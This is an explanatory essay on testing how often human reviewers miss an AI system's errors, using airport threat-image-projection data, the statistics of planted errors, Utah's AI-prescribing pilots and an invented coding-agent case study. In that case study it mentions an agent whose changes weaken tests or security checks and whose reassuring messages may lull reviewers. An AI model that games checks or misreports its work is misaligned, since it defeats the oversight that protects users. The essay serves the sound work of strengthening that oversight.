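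Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They compared screeners' TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and a TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding it.

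The difficulty of the covert test mattered much more than the screener's score. The odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. The choice of planted errors can therefore make the same reviewer look very good or very bad, which is the main reason to plant a fair sample of the system's real errors.

A common objection to planted errors is that they are easier to spot than real ones, and screeners at this airport did find a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting someone who scores 90% to find 90% of real threats. Some projected images look artificial, and in an earlier study screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that this could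 undermine the method. Screeners may also come to recognise the images. Scores rose over the four years while the airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year, and the data can't separate improved skill from familiarity with the images. With an AI system, the assessor can avoid some of these problems by planting the system's own errors unaltered and using each one only once per reviewer.

Another objection is that planting errors makes people more alert. Airports want that effect because real bombs are so rare. But a miss rate measured while the software adds items to 2.9% of bags, as it did here, applies only as long as the software keeps doing so. An organisation that plants errors for a month and then stops should expect its reviewers to miss more errors afterwards. It can either test with errors planted only as often as real ones occur, or keep planting them permanently so that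 reviewers stay more alert.

With instant feedback, a screener who learns that the software added nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests, which also cover hand searches. A reviewer of AI outputs could make the same mistake, so the assessor should hold back the results until the reviewer has finished the case.

The airport's data also didn't identify false alarms. The system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, many of them for reasons such as too much liquid. An airport that uses stored images of whole bags can include harmless ones and count how often screeners reject them. Similarly, a test of the people who review an AI system's outputs can include, unannounced, outputs that a thorough audit has found to be sound.

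### Judging a person and judging a team

Ranking individual reviewers takes far more data than most organisations will have. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling results over time and using a large, representative library of items. Buser and colleagues put numbers on this with a statistic called reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test L times as long has reliability

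L × r / (1 + (L − 1) × r)

At this airport, it took roughly 100 images per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 images, and the average screener saw 345 in six months.

Reliability fell over the four years, largely because nearly everyone was scoring well and the remaining differences were small. This is a problem for an employer who wants to find the weakest screener, but much less so for a safety argument, which usually depends on the miss rate of the whole team and can use pooled results. An assessor who pools results should still check that no shift or office is much worse than the rest, because each error reaches a particular reviewer, who may miss more than the average suggests.

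### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches every planted error. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of catching n errors in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The test supports a miss rate below p, at 95% confidence, once that chance falls to 5% or less. For a miss rate of 10%, 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%, so the test needs 29 errors. For 1% it needs 299. Each miss raises the number:

| Claim to support | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
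|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The assessor has to decide in advance how many errors to plant. Someone who keeps adding errors until the result looks good enough will reach the target by luck too often.

By the same formula, the 98 successful plant drills that Bridges and colleagues report would support a failure rate below about 3% for responding to an alarm once it is noticed, but not for noticing it. The formula also assumes that the drills were independent trials with the same chance of failure, which is doubtful for 12 different alarm responses. Planted errors raise the same difficulty, because 29 versions of one mistake show little about how the reviewer handles other mistakes.

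Planting errors at a realistic frequency makes large tests slow. At one planted error in every 200 outputs, a test with 29 errors takes 5,800 outputs, and one with 299 takes nearly 60,000. Few AI systems will stay unchanged for that long. There will therefore seldom be direct evidence that a human reviewer misses fewer than 1% of a system's errors, and a safety argument that depends on such a figure probably needs a different barrier.

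### Utah's first hundred patients

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample, plus all cases that involve side effects or are passed to a clinician.

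ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians independently review each of the first prescriptions and that 10% are sampled each month after that. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician and a weekly sample. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

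The first stage will provide evidence about the AI. If physicians agree with all of 100 prescriptions, similar physicians would probably object to fewer than 3% of its prescriptions. If they agree with 95, the objection rate is probably between 2% and 11%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the rate of such events is probably also below 3%, which is weak reassurance for a treatment that many thousands might use. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's chief medical adviser as saying that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

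None of these counts measures how many wrong prescriptions a physician approves. Agreement occurs when the AI and the physician are both right, and also when they are both wrong. Suppose 10 of the 100 prescriptions are wrong, and physicians never reject a good one:

| Physicians catch | Agreement with the AI | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 errors | 90% | Missed |
| 5 errors | 95% | Met |
| No errors | 100% | Met |

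The worse the physicians are at catching errors, the more easily the AI qualifies for looser oversight. The requirement of no serious adverse events is a partial safeguard, because evidence of harm to a patient doesn't depend on the physicians' review. Weekly patient check-ins may also reveal a treatment that isn't working. But a mild treatment can be wrong without doing visible harm, and acne can clear up on its own.

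If two physicians review each case separately, their disagreements would reveal some of the errors each one missed. For example, if one flags 6 errors and the other flags 5, with 3 in common, the first missed at least 2 and the second missed at least 3. The comparison would not reveal errors that both missed.

In Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, a second physician's review could raise the rate of agreement with the AI but not lower it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended in the first five months. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician supported 97% of the renewals. Nobody mentions a second review of the 91%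 that the first physician approved. The state has since begun an independent review.

To measure how often the physicians miss errors, the acne pilot would need planted cases, such as one where the treatment conflicts with an allergy in the patient's record. The first stage is too short to include enough of these at a realistic frequency, since 29 planted cases would make up more than a fifth of the work. Alternatively, outside dermatologists could judge a random sample of approved cases without seeing the AI's choice. The state's contract with the company, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), already allows anonymised data to be shared with approved auditors for statistical validation.

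### A full assessment with invented figures

Suppose a company's coding agent writes 20,000 changes a year, and a programmer reviews each one. The company will tolerate one uncaught harmful error per 500 changes. An audit of 8,000 past changes found harmful errors in 40 of them, or 0.5%, which means about 100 such errors a year.

The company first measures how often the programmers miss errors. They review human-written code containing 200 errors, with no description or test report from the agent, and miss 20, or 10%. If their misses were independent of the agent's errors, the rate of uncaught errors would be 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 changes. This is well within the limit, and the 10% matches the usual figure for a plant operator, so many assessors would stop here.

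The company then plants the 40 real errors among the programmers' normal reviews. At one in every 200 changes, this takes nearly five months. The programmers miss 14 of the 40 errors, or 35%. With so few errors, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 22% to 51%.

| Basis | Conditional miss rate | Uncaught errors | Uncaught errors per year | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed independence | 10% | 1 in 2,000 | 10 | Tenfold |
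| Best estimate from the test | 35% | 1 in 571 | 35 | 2.9-fold |
| Cautious end of the interval | 51% | 1 in 392 | 51 | Twofold |

Yang and Park provide a formula for the degree of dependence, as a percentage:

a = 100 × (m − w × k) / (w × (1 − k))

Here w is the number of agent errors in the test, m is the number that the programmers also missed, and k is the programmers' own miss rate. Independence predicts 40 × 0.1 = 4 misses. The programmers had 10 more than that, out of the 36 further misses that were possible:

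a = 100 × (14 − 4) / (40 × 0.9) = 28%

This lies between moderate and high dependence on the THERP scale. The value of a ranges from about 13% to 46% over the interval for the conditional miss rate. The uncertainty in k matters less. With 20 misses in 200, k could plausibly be from 7% to 15%, and a falls only from 30% to 24% over that range.

Yang and Park could not measure k and used a standard value of 0.001. With that value, the programmers' dependence would be 35%, because nearly every miss would count as a sign of dependence. Yang and Park also set negative results to zero. An assessor should keep the negative value, since it may mean the reviewer is strongest where the system is weak.

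The programmers can be credited with a twofold reduction in the error rate. The best estimate of 1 in 571 would meet the company's limit, but the data are also consistent with 1 in 392, which would not. Even this cautious figure could be too favourable, because the audit will have missed some of the agent's errors. The agent's true error rate would then be higher than 0.5%, and the missed errors are probably harder for the programmers to see as well.

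More testing alone wouldn't make the argument work. If the company planted 160 errors and the programmers again missed 35%, the cautious end of the range for the miss rate would be about 43%, which gives an overall rate of roughly 1 in 470. The programmers have to catch more errors, or the agent has to make fewer.

### Which changes would be worth making

The misses are easier to reduce once the company sorts them by type:

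| Type of error | Planted | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes or overwrites data | 12 | 1 |
| Shows one client's data to another | 16 | 10 |
| Weakens a test or security check | 12 | 3 |

The company also gives the same 40 changes to other programmers without the agent's descriptions or test reports, and they miss 10. So of the original 14 misses, about 4 are expected from the general miss rate, 6 reflect errors that are hard for people as well as for the agent, and 4 may come from the agent's reassuring messages. The last figure is only a guide, because a gap of 4 in 40 could easily be chance.

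The company can now compare its options. The hours and effects below are invented, but a real assessor could estimate them the same way.

| Change | Assumed effect | Uncaught errors per year | Extra hours per year | Hours per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35 | – | – |
| More training | Halves the miss rate, with the same dependence | 31 | 200 | 55 |
| Hide the agent's messages until the programmer has read the change | Removes their influence | 25 | 333 | 33 |
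| A second programmer for every change | Misses 60% of what the first one missed | 21 | 4,000 | 286 |
| An automatic test that searches as two different clients | Catches 8 of the 10 missed client-data errors | 15 | 80 | 4 |

Training does little because, with dependence at 28%, even programmers who never missed an ordinary error would let through 28 of the agent's errors a year. The second programmer prevents more errors but is very expensive. The automatic test is cheap and prevents the most errors because it targets those that both the agent and the programmers overlook. Hiding the agent's messages also looks worthwhile, but the company should first repeat that comparison with more errors.

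The company designed the new test after seeing which errors got through, so the test will probably catch a smaller share of other errors. The company should try the test and the programmers together on 40 fresh errors. If 6 get past both, the cautious end of the interval is a miss rate of about 29%, or one undetected error per 690 changes. That meets the limit, and the company can credit the programmers and the test jointly with slightly more than a threefold reduction. Until it has that result, it should assume one per 392 changes and keep the agent away from code that handles client data.
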